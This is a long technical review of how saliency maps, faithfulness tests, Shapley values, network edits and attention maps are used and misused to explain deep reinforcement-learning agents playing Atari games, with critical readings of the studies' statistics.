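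They used A2C, a common actor-critic training method, to train agents on the games Breakout and Amidar. For each altered situation, they made gradient, blur and object saliency maps.

### Moving the tunnel

In Breakout, they took a frame in which the gap in the bricks was bright on the saliency map and shifted the wall sideways. If the agent aims at tunnels, the gap should have stayed about equally bright wherever it was, but it dimmed when the wall moved left and brightened when the wall moved right. The paddle was on the right, which might have explained the difference, so they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left. The saliency pattern still did not move with the gap, nor did it when they mirrored the wall alone or the wall, ball and paddle together.

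Atrey and colleagues conclude that the bright patch on the saliency map depended on where the tunnel was. In ordinary play, a tunnel lights up after it forms, so it is easy to think that its presence alone caused the brightness.

The experiment tests only half of the hypothesis, though. The hypothesis includes a behaviour, hitting the ball towards the tunnel, but the experimenters compared only the maps. They did not count how often the agent sent the ball into a tunnel they had moved. An agent might keep aiming at tunnels even if its map changed.

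### Altering the score display

In Amidar, which resembles Pac-Man, the player covers a network of passages while avoiding enemies. The saliency maps highlighted the player's figure almost all the time, but they often highlighted the displayed score just as strongly. Atrey and colleagues hypothesized that the agent had learned to use the score as a guide to where to go next. Amidar is deterministic, so an agent that repeats the same moves gets the same sequence of scores and could use each score as a cue for its next move.

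They changed the displayed score in four ways and followed the first 1,000 time steps of play, averaging over 50 runs. They then measured how much each change altered the agent's reward and the score's brightness on the saliency map, and correlated the two differences over time.

| Change to the displayed score | Object map | Blur map | Gradient map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 | – |
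| Random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 | 0.281 |
| One number from 0 to 200 throughout | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286 |
| Starts at 3,000 and falls by 1 to 20 each step | 0.119 | −0.09 | 0.261 |

All four changes altered how much reward the agent collected, usually because it died early. Yet the brightness of the score followed nearly the same course as in normal play. For object maps, differences in brightness correlated only weakly with differences in reward (0.041 to 0.274), accounting for less than 8% of the variation in the reward differences even at the highest correlation. Atrey and colleagues infer that one cannot work out an agent's behaviour from what is salient, since similar maps went with different behaviour.

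The paper's text describes all but one of these correlations as insignificant, but its appendix table gives p-values below 0.001 for three of the four object-map results. Those p-values are too small, because they are consistent with a calculation that treats 1,000 successive time steps as independent observations, although neighboring steps are similar. Part of the correlation may also come from the procedure. When an agent died, the experimenters froze its reward and set the saliency to zero for the remaining steps, which could leave both lower than they would otherwise have been.

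The experiment did support the maps in one respect. They marked the score as important, and altering the score changed how well the agent played, which would not have happened if the agent had ignored the display. The evidence still does not support the idea that brightness in the maps tracks performance.

The hypothesis would predict this harm, since an agent that uses the score to guide its actions should do worse when the score is wrong. But the harm could also occur because unfamiliar numbers disrupt the network. A score that counts down from 3,000 never appears in real play, so redrawing the screen from an altered game state can still produce an unfamiliar screen. Neither the experiment nor the saliency map can distinguish between these explanations.

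### Near and distant enemies

Atrey and colleagues had the impression that enemies in the Amidar saliency maps became brighter as they approached the player. The obvious explanation is that the agent had learned to identify nearby enemies so it could avoid them.

They first checked the impression against 1,000 frames of ordinary play, correlating each enemy's brightness with its distance from the player. Then they moved salient enemies closer or farther away at each time step. If the explanation holds, brightness should fall as distance grows, so the correlations should be negative.

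For object maps, two of the five correlations in ordinary play were statistically significant, but they were small and had opposite signs. One enemy was brighter when near (−0.275) and another when far away (0.119). After the interventions, none of the five was significant, and the largest was −0.063. The paper also reports a correlation of −0.298 with a p-value of 0.35 for one enemy. This is probably a misprint for −0.0298, which would give that p-value over 1,000 frames.

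Atrey and colleagues write that they also found no correlation with the other two kinds of map, but their appendix does not support this.

| Map | Significant in ordinary play | Range of correlations | Significant after intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 2 of 5 | −0.275 to 0.119, without the likely misprint | 0 of 5 |
| Blur | 5 of 5 | −0.320 to −0.191 | 1 of 5 |
| Gradient | 4 of 5 | −0.145 to −0.055 | No usable result |

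With blur maps, every enemy was somewhat brighter when it was near, so people who noticed this pattern were right. The interventions gave little evidence that distance caused it, since only one enemy showed a significant effect, with a correlation of −0.126. For gradient maps, the table lists every slope, correlation and p-value after intervention as zero. A correlation of zero should have a p-value of 1, so these entries look like a failed calculation, although Atrey and colleagues read them as evidence that distance has no effect.

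The interventions also used less data than the observations. Sample sizes calculated from the published figures for object maps are only about 110 to 150 for four of the five enemies. That would usually be enough to detect a correlation as large as −0.275, but one of 0.119 could easily go unnoticed. The causal explanation remains unsupported, though the evidence against it is limited for the weakest effects.

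### The map and the reading of the map

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps cannot be trusted to reflect causal relationships between human concepts and an agent's behaviour. They recommend using the maps to suggest hypotheses, which an experimenter then tests. The recommendation is sound, and their case studies show why a plausible explanation needs testing.

The case studies do not establish that the maps were wrong about the network. They rest on the premise that, because a trained network stays the same, a concept it has learned should be equally salient wherever it appears. If the Breakout network responded only to gaps on one side of the wall, because it always dug there in training, a perfectly accurate map would change when the gap moved. The error would be in calling the bright patch "the tunnel", when the network had learned to use only a gap in that part of the screen.

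The hint-pixel test supported the same conclusion, since blur maps highlighted the pixels that the agents needed. A map can correctly show which pixels affect the output even when someone's interpretation of it is wrong. Checking the map itself requires comparing it with changes in the network's output.

The case studies also cover only one agent design and two games, and Atrey and colleagues chose the hypotheses by watching for "atypical, interesting or popular behaviors". They call their choice of agent arbitrary because they wanted to examine a method of explanation, not a particular agent. That is fair, since one counterexample is enough to show that an inference can fail, but it doesn't show how often the inference fails. Atrey and colleagues also warn that repeated interventions would work poorly on agents with a memory, such as those of Greydanus and colleagues.

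### Pong with a hidden or lazy opponent

Delfosse and colleagues provide another case, with Pong agents trained by different methods. Importance maps of these agents had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which a competent player would watch. The agents averaged 16.4 points in normal play, but when the experimenters hid the opponent's paddle, they fell to the level of a program that moves at random, which scores −20.7 in the normal game.

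Delfosse and colleagues recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle every ten frames over 100,000 frames of random play and found a correlation of 99.6%, so the rewards give the agent little reason to rely on the ball rather than the paddle. The ball also flickers on the screen, which they suspect makes the paddle the more dependable clue.

They say the result calls the faithfulness and the granularity of such maps into question. The case for poor granularity is stronger. The maps correctly marked the opponent's paddle as important, since hiding it ruined the agents' play. But they could not show that the agents used the paddle as a stand-in for the ball. A viewer who sees all three objects highlighted will naturally assume that the agent watches the ball to hit it and the opponent to get the ball past.

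It is less clear whether the maps were right to highlight the ball. The agents could not play from the ball alone, but they may have needed it for something, such as judging when it would arrive. Hiding the ball and leaving the opponent visible would help settle this.

Hiding a paddle changes only the picture, so it is closer to masking an object than to changing the game. Another version of the test changes the game by making the opponent stop moving after it returns the ball. Its paddle stays visible but no longer follows the ball while the ball travels to the agent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) reports that this change also lowers the agents' performance. This result is better evidence of a shortcut than the result of hiding the paddle, because every object is still on the screen and only the link between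 opponent and ball has been removed.

### When easier games are harder

Both versions of Pong come from the toolkit *HackAtari* (2024), which originally offered 50 variations on 16 games. By 2025 it had more than 224 variations on over 33 games. The Atari games' source code isn't public, so the toolkit changes values in the console's memory during play.

Blüml and colleagues tested whether agents cope when a game becomes easier. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, one variation stops all the cars. In Space Invaders, another shifts the player's shields by one to three pixels, a change that people often don't notice. Added difficulty could explain a failure on a harder game, but not on an easier one.

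Agents trained with several methods played 17 games, and those from every method did significantly worse on the variations. A comparison with people used 15 games and one variation of each. The 128 or 134 participants (the paper gives both numbers) practised a game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played the variation for 15. Their scores rose on 13 of the games, fell slightly on Bank Heist and fell clearly on Ms. Pacman, whose maze had changed. Even the most robust deep agent, trained with the IMPALA method, lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 games.

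The comparison exaggerates how common such failures are. Blüml and colleagues chose these 15 games because most agents did worse on the variations, while they expected people to do no worse. Participants also played the variation after half an hour of practice, and no control group kept playing the original, so some of their improvement may have come from practice.

A fall in score does not identify the shortcut behind it, either. Blüml and colleagues take the failures as proof that agents choose the right actions for the wrong reasons. In Pong, they tested for a specific shortcut by changing the game so that it no longer worked. But an agent that fails after a change of colour may only be reacting to an unfamiliar screen, and finding out what it had relied on would take further experiments. Blüml and colleagues argue that altering the game is the only way to expose an agent's shortcuts,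 because importance maps show where the decisive input is but not how the agent uses it.

### Totals per object, checked against behaviour

Beylier, Selder and colleagues are more optimistic in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025, revised 2026). They accept Atrey and colleagues' criticism that people build explanations from individual saliency maps and rarely test those explanations. To address this, they turn the maps into numbers and check those against what agents do.

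They begin with a fixed set of 50 inputs in which someone has labelled every object. For most of the work they use layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a network's output back to the pixels. The total for object *j* is:

h(j) = (1/N) Σₓ Σₖ Rₖ(x) · Rⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾(x)

Here *x* runs over the *N* inputs and *k* over the most relevant neurons in the last hidden layer, enough to cover 90% of the relevance. Rₖ(x) is neuron *k*'s share of the output, and Rⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾(x) is how much of that neuron's relevance traces back to the pixels of object *j*. Beylier and colleagues call the set of totals an attention profile, although the networks have no attention mechanism. The inputs stay the same throughout training, so any change in the profile must come from the network's weights.

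Beylier and colleagues' best evidence comes from Breakout. They trained ten agents with each of four methods. A2C and PPO learn a policy directly, while DQN and QR-DQN learn Q-values. By the end of training, bricks accounted for about 60% of the profile in DQN and QR-DQN agents but only about 20% in A2C and PPO agents. The researchers then changed the colour of the bricks. The DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward at points during training, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Recolouring a similar number of pixels in the score display and the wall above made no measurable difference to any of the agents.

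Three of the four methods scored around 400 (DQN scored about 200), so the scores alone would not have shown which agents were fragile. The control with the score and wall rules out the possibility that DQN agents fail whenever any colours change.

Beylier and colleagues also investigated why the agents depended on the bricks. DQN and QR-DQN learn from a buffer of stored moments of play. With larger buffers, the bricks' share rose from about 25% to about 60%. DQN agents with smaller buffers relied less on the bricks and coped better with the new colour. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN, and these results average only three agents per setting.

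In a second experiment, Beylier and colleagues built a version of Pong with two balls. One group of agents earned nothing from the second ball, while another gained a point for hitting it and lost a point for missing it. The first group's profiles gave more weight to the ordinary ball and the second group's to the extra ball. The researchers then gave 20 agents from each group 100 trials in which an agent could reach only one of the balls. Agents mostly went for the ball with the larger share of the profile, and swapping the balls' colours did not change this. Agents that earned nothing from the second ball still went for it sometimes, and it had a share in their profiles too.

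This agreement is weaker evidence than the brick test. The rewards shaped both the profiles and the choices, so the two could agree even if the profiles did not measure what drove each choice.

The weakest case involves a simulated arm with 26 muscles that had to press whichever of four coloured buttons a display indicated. Agents trained with the buttons in fixed places relied more on their sense of the arm's position than on vision. When Beylier and colleagues trained other agents with buttons that moved at random, the buttons received a significantly larger share of the saliency (p = 0.009). They suggest that the first agents had overfitted to the fixed layout, much as a person relies on muscle memory. That is plausible, but moving the buttons for the agents trained with fixed ones would test it more directly than comparing agents with different training. The agents trained with moving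 buttons also performed very badly, averaging −4.5 against 76.4 for the fixed-button agents, so their saliency profiles are doubtful evidence of how to do the task well.

Beylier and colleagues repeated their main Breakout and Pong analyses with gradient maps, smoothed gradient maps, and blur maps, and the main patterns held. But these maps placed more than 60% of their saliency on the background, which a profile of objects does not include. In the A2C and PPO agents, the analysed layer feeds both the policy and the estimate of state value, so an object's share of saliency may reflect either one.

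They also acknowledge that someone must choose the objects in advance, and that this choice can hide relations such as distances and speeds. In Delfosse and colleagues' Pong, the opponent's paddle could have a large share in a profile that doesn't show that the agent used that paddle to locate the ball.

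## Scoring whether a map tracks the network

Moving a tunnel or stopping an opponent tests what someone has concluded from a saliency map. Two automatic tests give evidence about whether the map itself is right about the network. In parameter randomisation, an experimenter scrambles the network's weights and measures how much the map changes. In the insertion test, the experimenter covers the whole screen and uncovers it in the map's order of importance. Neither test requires anyone to interpret a picture, so both can run on thousands of screens.

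### Scrambling the weights

An agent's weights hold everything it has learned. If a program draws nearly the same map for the trained network as for one with random weights, the map can contain little information about what the agent learned.

Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this idea into a procedure for image classifiers. They made a map for the trained network, then replaced the network's weights with random numbers one layer at a time, starting with the output layer, until no trained weights were left. After each replacement they made a new map and measured how similar it was to the original. Their measures included rank correlation, which is high if the same pixels rank near the top in both maps, structural similarity, which compares the maps patch by patch, and a comparison of the edges in the maps. If a map depends on what the network learned,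 similarity should fall.

Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed when the experimenters scrambled the network's layers, as they should. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient map that discards negative gradients during the backward pass, hardly changed however many layers were scrambled. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, an image filter that involves no trained network. Anyone judging by eye would have liked them because they neatly traced the outline of the bird in the photograph.

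For some other methods, the result depended on how the maps were compared. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, and its scores can be positive or negative. Its maps still looked alike after several rounds of randomizing the network because the outline of the bird remained. But the signs soon became jumbled, and the rank correlation of the signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

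Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised over 95% of them. These networks had learned nothing general about how images relate to labels, yet guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit, as if its shape justified the answer.

A map can pass this test without tracking the network. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) proved that maps of pure noise do extremely well. Structural similarity depends on how much two maps vary together, and two unrelated noise patterns don't vary together at all. A program that ignored the network and generated new noise each time would therefore pass. Gradient maps are noisy, which may have helped them pass.

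A faithful map can also fail the randomisation test. Randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact, and if the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the upper layers can't either, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark before and after. Some networks also have connections that skip layers, so randomising one layer may barely change the output, and a faithful map should then barely change either. When Binder and colleagues blurred parts of images in order of claimed importance and measured how much the prediction fell, guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation clearly beat the gradient methods, although they had done worse under randomisation. The randomisation test can therefore detect a method that ignores the network, but it is a poor way to rank methods that depend on it.

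### Five methods on four Atari games

Huber and colleagues believed their 2021 benchmark was the first to compare how faithful different saliency methods are to deep reinforcement-learning agents. They trained agents with DQN, which learns Q-values, on Ms. Pacman, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout, and took 1,000 screens from each game. The agents played Breakout and Space Invaders very well and the other two games badly.

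All five methods alter the screen and record the resulting Q-values. Two of them are the blur score and SARFA. Occlusion Sensitivity blacks out a small square and records how far the Q-value of the chosen action drops. RISE covers the screen with many random masks and gives a pixel a high score if Q-values tend to be high when it is visible. LIME divides the screen into patches of similar pixels, deletes various combinations of patches, and fits a simple model to the resulting Q-values, using the model's weights as the patches' scores. Huber and colleagues ran LIME with three ways of dividing the screen.

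Most of the maps changed substantially as the layers became random, but scrambling the output layer changed the blur maps little. This is a serious failing, since the output layer converts the network's internal activity into Q-values and so has the most direct effect on the move.

To find the cause, Huber and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time. Using black circles instead of blurred ones made almost no difference. When they replaced the original formula, the sum of squared changes for all actions, with the drop for the chosen action alone, the maps became far more dependent on the output layer. They think the original formula picks up any general disturbance in the output layer. A patch that strongly disturbs the lower layers will change some outputs whatever the output weights are.

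A constant shift still distorts the new formula's result, as it did Iyer and colleagues' object score. A method can therefore pass the randomisation test and still fail to distinguish a good situation from a good move.

For LIME, two of the three similarity measures fell as they should, but the one that compares edges stayed very high. LIME divides the screen into patches without using the network's weights, so every map of a given screen has the same borders between patches. The high edge similarity is therefore probably weak evidence of whether the scores inside the patches depend on the network.

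### Uncovering the screen

The insertion test begins with a screen that is entirely black or entirely random noise. The program uncovers the 84 pixels that the map ranks highest, runs the network, and records its output for the action the agent chose on the full screen. It then uncovers the next 84. The screen has 84 by 84 pixels, so the picture is complete after 84 steps. If the map has found what the agent depends on, the output should recover early. The score is the area under the curve, which amounts to the average output over the steps:

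A = (1/N) Σₖ f(xₖ)

Here xₖ is the screen after *k* of the *N* steps and f is the output being measured. Huber and colleagues used the Q-value, divided by its value on the full screen, to test what bears on the situation, and the advantage to test what bears on the choice of move. They combined each output with two kinds of covering, which gave four versions of the test. They also scored maps of random numbers as a baseline.

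Huber and colleagues helped the methods by tuning their settings on the insertion test itself. They tried 4,918 combinations on ten screens and kept those that did best, as long as a map took no more than three seconds to make. The scores for the advantage were as follows.

| Game and covering | SARFA | Occlusion | Blur | RISE | LIME, three versions | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pacman, black | 1.70 | 1.23 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.64 to 0.94 | 0.06 |
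| Frostbite, black | 1.22 | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.26 to 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Space Invaders, black | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.24 to 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Breakout, black | 0.53 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.24 to 0.71 | 0.07 |
| Ms. Pacman, noise | −0.74 | −0.52 | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.44 to −0.36 | −0.22 |
| Frostbite, noise | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.20 to 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Space Invaders, noise | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.76 to 0.87 | 0.89 |
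| Breakout, noise | −0.92 | −0.42 | −1.52 | 0.85 | −0.70 to −0.05 | −0.76 |

With black covering, SARFA came first in three games and second in Breakout, and nearly every method beat the random maps. With noise, the methods lost that advantage, and the random maps scored higher than every real method on Frostbite and Space Invaders.

The safe conclusion is that the real maps did no better than random ones, not that they did worse. The gaps of 0.02 to 0.23 are small compared with the variation in scores between screens, which has a standard deviation of about 1 on Frostbite and 3 to 4 on Space Invaders. If the 1,000 Frostbite screens were independent, the widest gap on that game would be unlikely to arise by chance. But the screens come from a continuous stream of play, where neighbouring screens are alike, and Huber and colleagues report no significance test.

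When parts of the image were covered in black and the Q-value was the measure, Occlusion Sensitivity did best on Frostbite and Ms. Pacman, and LIME did best on the other two games. Huber and colleagues recommend SARFA for explaining the choice of action, and Occlusion Sensitivity or RISE for explaining the value of the situation. The maps they examined are consistent with this recommendation, since every method except SARFA regularly highlighted the displayed score, which is a good guide to how the game is going, and no SARFA map did.

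### Why the insertion test is partly circular

SARFA's poor results with noise had a simple cause. The tuned version of SARFA blacked out parts of the screen to make its maps, as did Occlusion Sensitivity. Huber and colleagues made new maps with blur for SARFA and grey squares for Occlusion Sensitivity, and left the other settings alone. On Ms. Pacman the results reversed:

| Map | Output measured | Test with black | Test with noise |
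|---|---|---|---|
| SARFA, made with black | Advantage | 1.70 | −0.74 |
| SARFA, made with blur | Advantage | 0.23 | 1.12 |
| Random map | Advantage | 0.06 | −0.22 |
| Occlusion, made with black | Q-value | 3.08 | 0.54 |
| Occlusion, made with grey | Q-value | 0.32 | 2.98 |
| Random map | Q-value | 0.53 | 0.85 |

Uniform noise averages out to grey, which may be why the two go together even though they are different. The same reversal occurred on Frostbite. The gains on Space Invaders were smaller, and on Breakout neither method clearly benefited.

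Only the way of hiding pixels changed. The agent and the screens stayed the same, so whatever the agent depended on did too. A map made with black squares records how the network reacts when part of the screen turns black, and a test with black covering measures how it reacts when parts of a blacked-out screen are restored. A high score therefore mostly confirms that the network reacts consistently to blackness. It is much weaker evidence about what the agent uses on an unaltered screen.

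The test is only partly circular. The map comes from hiding one small area of an otherwise complete screen, whereas the test starts with a hidden screen and reveals thousands of pixels in combination, so a map could easily do well at one and badly at the other. Huber and colleagues chose insertion over deletion, which removes the most important pixels first, because deletion is even closer to how the maps are made. Black is also a reasonable choice for hiding pixels in many Atari games because it resembles the background, so blacking out an object more or less removes it. But agents never see a mostly black Ms. Pacman screen during training, and these agents sometimes gave a completely covered screen a higher value than the real one.

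The Q-value scores have another peculiarity. Every curve ends at 1, because the program divides by the Q-value of the full screen. Under black covering, random maps averaged about 0.5 in three of the games, which is what a steady climb from 0 to 1 would produce. Occlusion Sensitivity's 3.08 on Ms. Pacman therefore seems to mean that partly uncovered screens had, on average, three times the Q-value of the complete one. (Screens with a Q-value near zero could inflate the average.)

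This could happen if pellets appear first and ghosts last, because until the ghosts appear the network sees a maze full of rewards and no danger. Occlusion Sensitivity produces that order because its scores are signed, so an object that lowers the Q-value goes to the bottom of the ranking. The blur formula, which scored only 0.66, squares the changes, so ghosts and pellets can both rank near the top. Ghosts may matter to the agent as much as pellets do, so some of the gap between the two methods may come from how they treat the sign of a change and have little to do with faithfulness.

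Other versions of the test have related problems. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, point out that retraining the network on covered images to make them familiar means testing a different network. Parameter randomisation also changes the network. It is hard to score a map without changing either the network or its inputs.

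Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DeepFaith*, note that measures of faithfulness often give conflicting results. They put ten such measures into a common mathematical form and trained a network to produce explanations that do well on all of them. Across 12 tasks with images, text and tables, the network's explanations had the best overall scores. But all ten measures rely on removing or restoring parts of the input, so an explanation optimised for them inherits any flaws in that approach, and the same measures can't serve as independent evidence that the explanation is faithful.

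### What Shapley values divide up

Saliency methods that alter one part of the screen at a time miss anything that has a backup, such as a square guarded by two knights. Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, deal with this by considering every combination. Suppose v(C) is the output when only the features in the set C are known. The share of the credit that goes to feature *i*, out of *n* features, is

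φᵢ = Σ_C [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

where C runs over all sets that leave out *i*. This is the same as revealing the features one by one in a random order and averaging how much the output changes when *i* arrives. If a move works as long as either knight is present, the first knight to arrive makes all the difference and the other makes none. Each comes first half the time, so each gets half the credit.

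*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives the example of a parliament with parties of 49, 49 and 2 members. Any two parties make a majority and no party has one alone, so Shapley values give each party a third of the credit, even the one with 2 members.

Shapley values are the only way of dividing credit that meets a short list of conditions. The shares add up to the whole change in output. Features that always make the same difference get equal shares, and a feature that never makes a difference gets nothing. If one combines two games, the shares combine in the same proportions. These conditions don't determine which quantity to divide, and for an agent there are several candidates. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) showed how much the answers can differ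 depending on that choice.

Their simplest example is a grid where the best move is always north. Each move loses 1 point and reaching the goal earns 10, so moving north is worth 8 in the two squares farther from the goal and 9 in the two nearer ones. An observer who knows nothing about the agent's position would predict the average, 8.5. Learning that the agent is in the far row changes the prediction to 8, so the row coordinate gets a Shapley value of −0.5. But the agent would go north and earn 8 whether or not it knew its row. The −0.5 therefore correctly describes the row's effect on the prediction, but its effect on the agent's performance is 0.

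The opposite error occurs in noughts and crosses. A perfect player facing a perfect opponent always draws, so the predicted result is 0 in every position and every square gets a Shapley value of 0, including the two opposing marks that force the player to block. Beechey and colleagues also imagine an agent at a junction where the left and right routes are equally short. It turns left if it sees a road sign and right if it doesn't. The sign should get a lot of credit for the turn but none for the agent's performance.

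The 2025 framework therefore separates behaviour (what the agent does), outcomes (what reward follows) and predictions (what reward the agent expects). For behaviour, it takes the change in an action's probability when the agent goes from knowing none of the features to knowing all of them, and divides that change among the features. For outcomes, it divides the change in the reward the agent collects when it has to act without some of the features. Neither version of Huber and colleagues' insertion test measures outcomes, because the agent never plays on from a partly covered screen.

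The number of combinations doubles with every added feature, so computing exact Shapley values for thousands of pixels is infeasible. A follow-up paper, *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), aims to approximate them.

It is harder to decide what to put in place of an unknown feature. Consider an imaginary Pong agent whose network uses only the ball, in a game where the opponent's paddle is always level with the ball. If the program fills in the missing ball with positions that fit the visible paddle, the paddle alone reveals where the ball is. The ball and paddle then each get half the credit, although the network ignores the paddle. An agent that used only the paddle would get the same explanation, and an engineer would need to tell the two agents apart. If the program fills in each object independently, the credit goes to the right object, but the network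 has to respond to screens that never occur in normal play. Beechey and colleagues prefer to preserve the correlations between objects when filling them in. Earlier applications of Shapley values to agents mostly used a software package that ignores these correlations.

### Proofs that attribution can fail

The Pong problem has a general form. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint with a machine-checked proof, shows that when features rise and fall together, no full ranking of them can be both faithful to each model and stable from one model to another. The proof assumes only that equally good models can rely on different features. One training run might produce a Pong agent that follows the ball, and another an equally successful agent that follows the opponent, so a faithful ranking has to differ between them. This matters less for explaining a single agent than for saying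 what Pong agents in general rely on.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for neural networks and other moderately flexible models, attribution methods that are both complete and linear can do no better than random guessing when someone uses them to infer how the model behaves. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from some baseline, and linear if its scores for a sum of models are the sums of the scores for each model. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular implementation of Shapley values, have both properties.

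For example, suppose a network's only input is the height *h* of the ball, and the baseline is h = 0. Compare two possible outputs, f(h) = h and g(h) = 3h − 2h². Both are 0 at the baseline and 1 at h = 1, so a complete method has to give the ball a score of 1 in both cases. But raising the ball slightly above h = 1 would increase f and decrease g. The score doesn't distinguish these cases, whereas running the network once more with the ball slightly higher would.

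Bilodeau and colleagues similarly recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then testing it by running the model repeatedly, which can work better than a complex attribution method. Their theorems show that these methods can fail, but not that they always do. The theorems don't cover the blur score or SARFA because neither is linear, but that is no evidence that they work better.

### Looking for a known answer

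In every test so far, we don't know what the network really depends on. Yang and colleagues address this by planting a dependence, much as Greydanus and colleagues did with hint pixels. They retrain an image classifier on pictures in which a small trigger pattern goes with a label they chose. The trigger then controls the classifier's answer, so a good map should highlight it. Using the map to choose which pixels to replace, they swap pixels in the triggered picture for those in the clean original and measure how the prediction changes. This avoids filling the picture with black or noise. But the work concerns classifiers, and a planted trigger may be as easy to find as the hint pixels were.

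*A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, June 2026) proposed using the games console as a known answer for testing explanations. The Atari 2600 has a simple processor and 128 bytes of memory, and each game is a fixed program, so one can trace every pixel to its cause. The researchers built two software versions of the console that can compute gradients through the whole machine. On all 64 games they tried, both versions matched an existing emulator in every byte of memory and every pixel.

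Their demonstration uses Space Invaders, where the joystick moves the player's cannon by changing a position that can only be a whole number. The slope through that step is zero, so a simple gradient map would show the joystick having no effect on the screen. This is an unusual case in which someone can prove that a gradient map has missed a real cause. When Maier and colleagues substituted a smooth approximation for the step, the slopes for "right" fell entirely on the cannon. Working backwards from a cannon moving right, they got +35.7 for pushing right, −35.7 for left, and 0 for up and down, which agrees with how the game works.

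Maier and colleagues say that they have not yet compared saliency methods or studied a trained agent. Their emulator shows how the game works. It could show how the ball's position in memory becomes pixels on the screen, but not whether the agent relies on the ball, because the agent's network is a separate system. Success on the console would show that a saliency method works on a human-written program, which might not be much like a network that nobody designed.

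### Editing the network

Another approach is to change the part of the network that an explanation refers to. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) did this in *Understanding RL Vision* with an agent trained on CoinRun, a platform game whose levels vary at random. They used attribution on one of the network's hidden layers to find features that seemed to detect particular objects, such as buzzsaws and enemies, and to see how each feature affected the agent's estimate of a state's value. Then they edited the weights to blind the agent to one kind of hazard and recorded what caused it to fail.

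The edited agents failed more often because of the hazard in question but otherwise played much the same. This result is convincing because the edit had the specific effect the explanation predicted, while careless damage to a network would make an agent worse at everything. The edit also added no black squares or noise to the screen.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) tested a more ambitious explanation of an agent that played Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a careless push can make the level unsolvable. They trained simple classifiers to read from the network's internal activity where the agent would later walk and which way it would push the boxes. Such classifiers can succeed even if the network never uses this information, so they also altered the activity to represent a different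 route, and found that this could steer the agent along it.

Edits like these test a claim about a specific part of the network, which an insertion score cannot do. But they require full access to the weights and a lot of work on a single agent. Hilton and colleagues could blind their agent to buzzsaws only because they had already found a feature that responded to buzzsaws.

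## Attention maps read as explanations

Some agents' networks contain an attention layer, which gives every part of the screen a weight and passes on a weighted sum. Anyone can draw those weights over the screen as an attention map, without blurring patches or computing gradients. Nobody had tested any of the nine attention-based claims in Atrey and colleagues' survey, though the bright areas of such a map are easy to read as the agent's reasons.

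### A weighted sum of the screen

Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, built an agent of this kind for 57 Atari games. A convolutional network with a memory turns each frame into a grid of 27 by 20 cells. Each cell holds two lists of numbers: a key, which works like a label, and a value, which is the content to pass on. Both lists include a code for the cell's position. A second memory, which also chooses the agent's actions, produces another list of numbers, the query. The layer multiplies the query by each cell's key, number by number, and adds up the products to give the cell a score:

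scoreᵢ = Σₗ qₗ Kᵢₗ

Softmax turns the scores into weights *wᵢ* that add up to 1, and the layer uses them to sum the values:

answer = Σᵢ wᵢ Vᵢ

The table gives a worked example for three cells of an imaginary Pong screen. The first number in each key marks something ball-like, and the second marks something paddle-like. The query is (2, 1), and each value is the height of the object in the cell.

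| Cell | Key | Score | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.67 | 10 |
| Opponent's paddle | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.24 | 10 |
| Empty corner | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.09 | 0 |

The answer is 0.67 × 10 + 0.24 × 10 + 0.09 × 0 = 9.1, and the attention map would show a bright ball and a dimmer paddle. Mott and colleagues' agent does this calculation for four queries at every step, so each frame has four attention maps. The queries come from the memory's state after the previous step, so the current frame affects the weights only through the keys.

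Attention weights affect the agent's action through the attention layer's output, unlike a blur map, which one could delete without changing the agent. But the layer does not output reasons. "It moved up because it was watching the ball" is an interpretation that a person adds after training, so it needs testing as much as any other post-hoc explanation.

### Trip wires and routes through the maze

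The attention agent's median score was 407% on a scale where 100% is the human benchmark, against 285% for the better of two comparison agents without attention. Mott and colleagues then looked for strategies in the maps. In Space Invaders, spots of attention followed the player's ship on both sides, and the ship moved away when a bullet crossed one, so they called the spots "trip wires". In Ms. Pacman, attention ran along the corridors ahead of the player. They took this as a sign that the agent scans possible routes and picks a safe or rewarding one.

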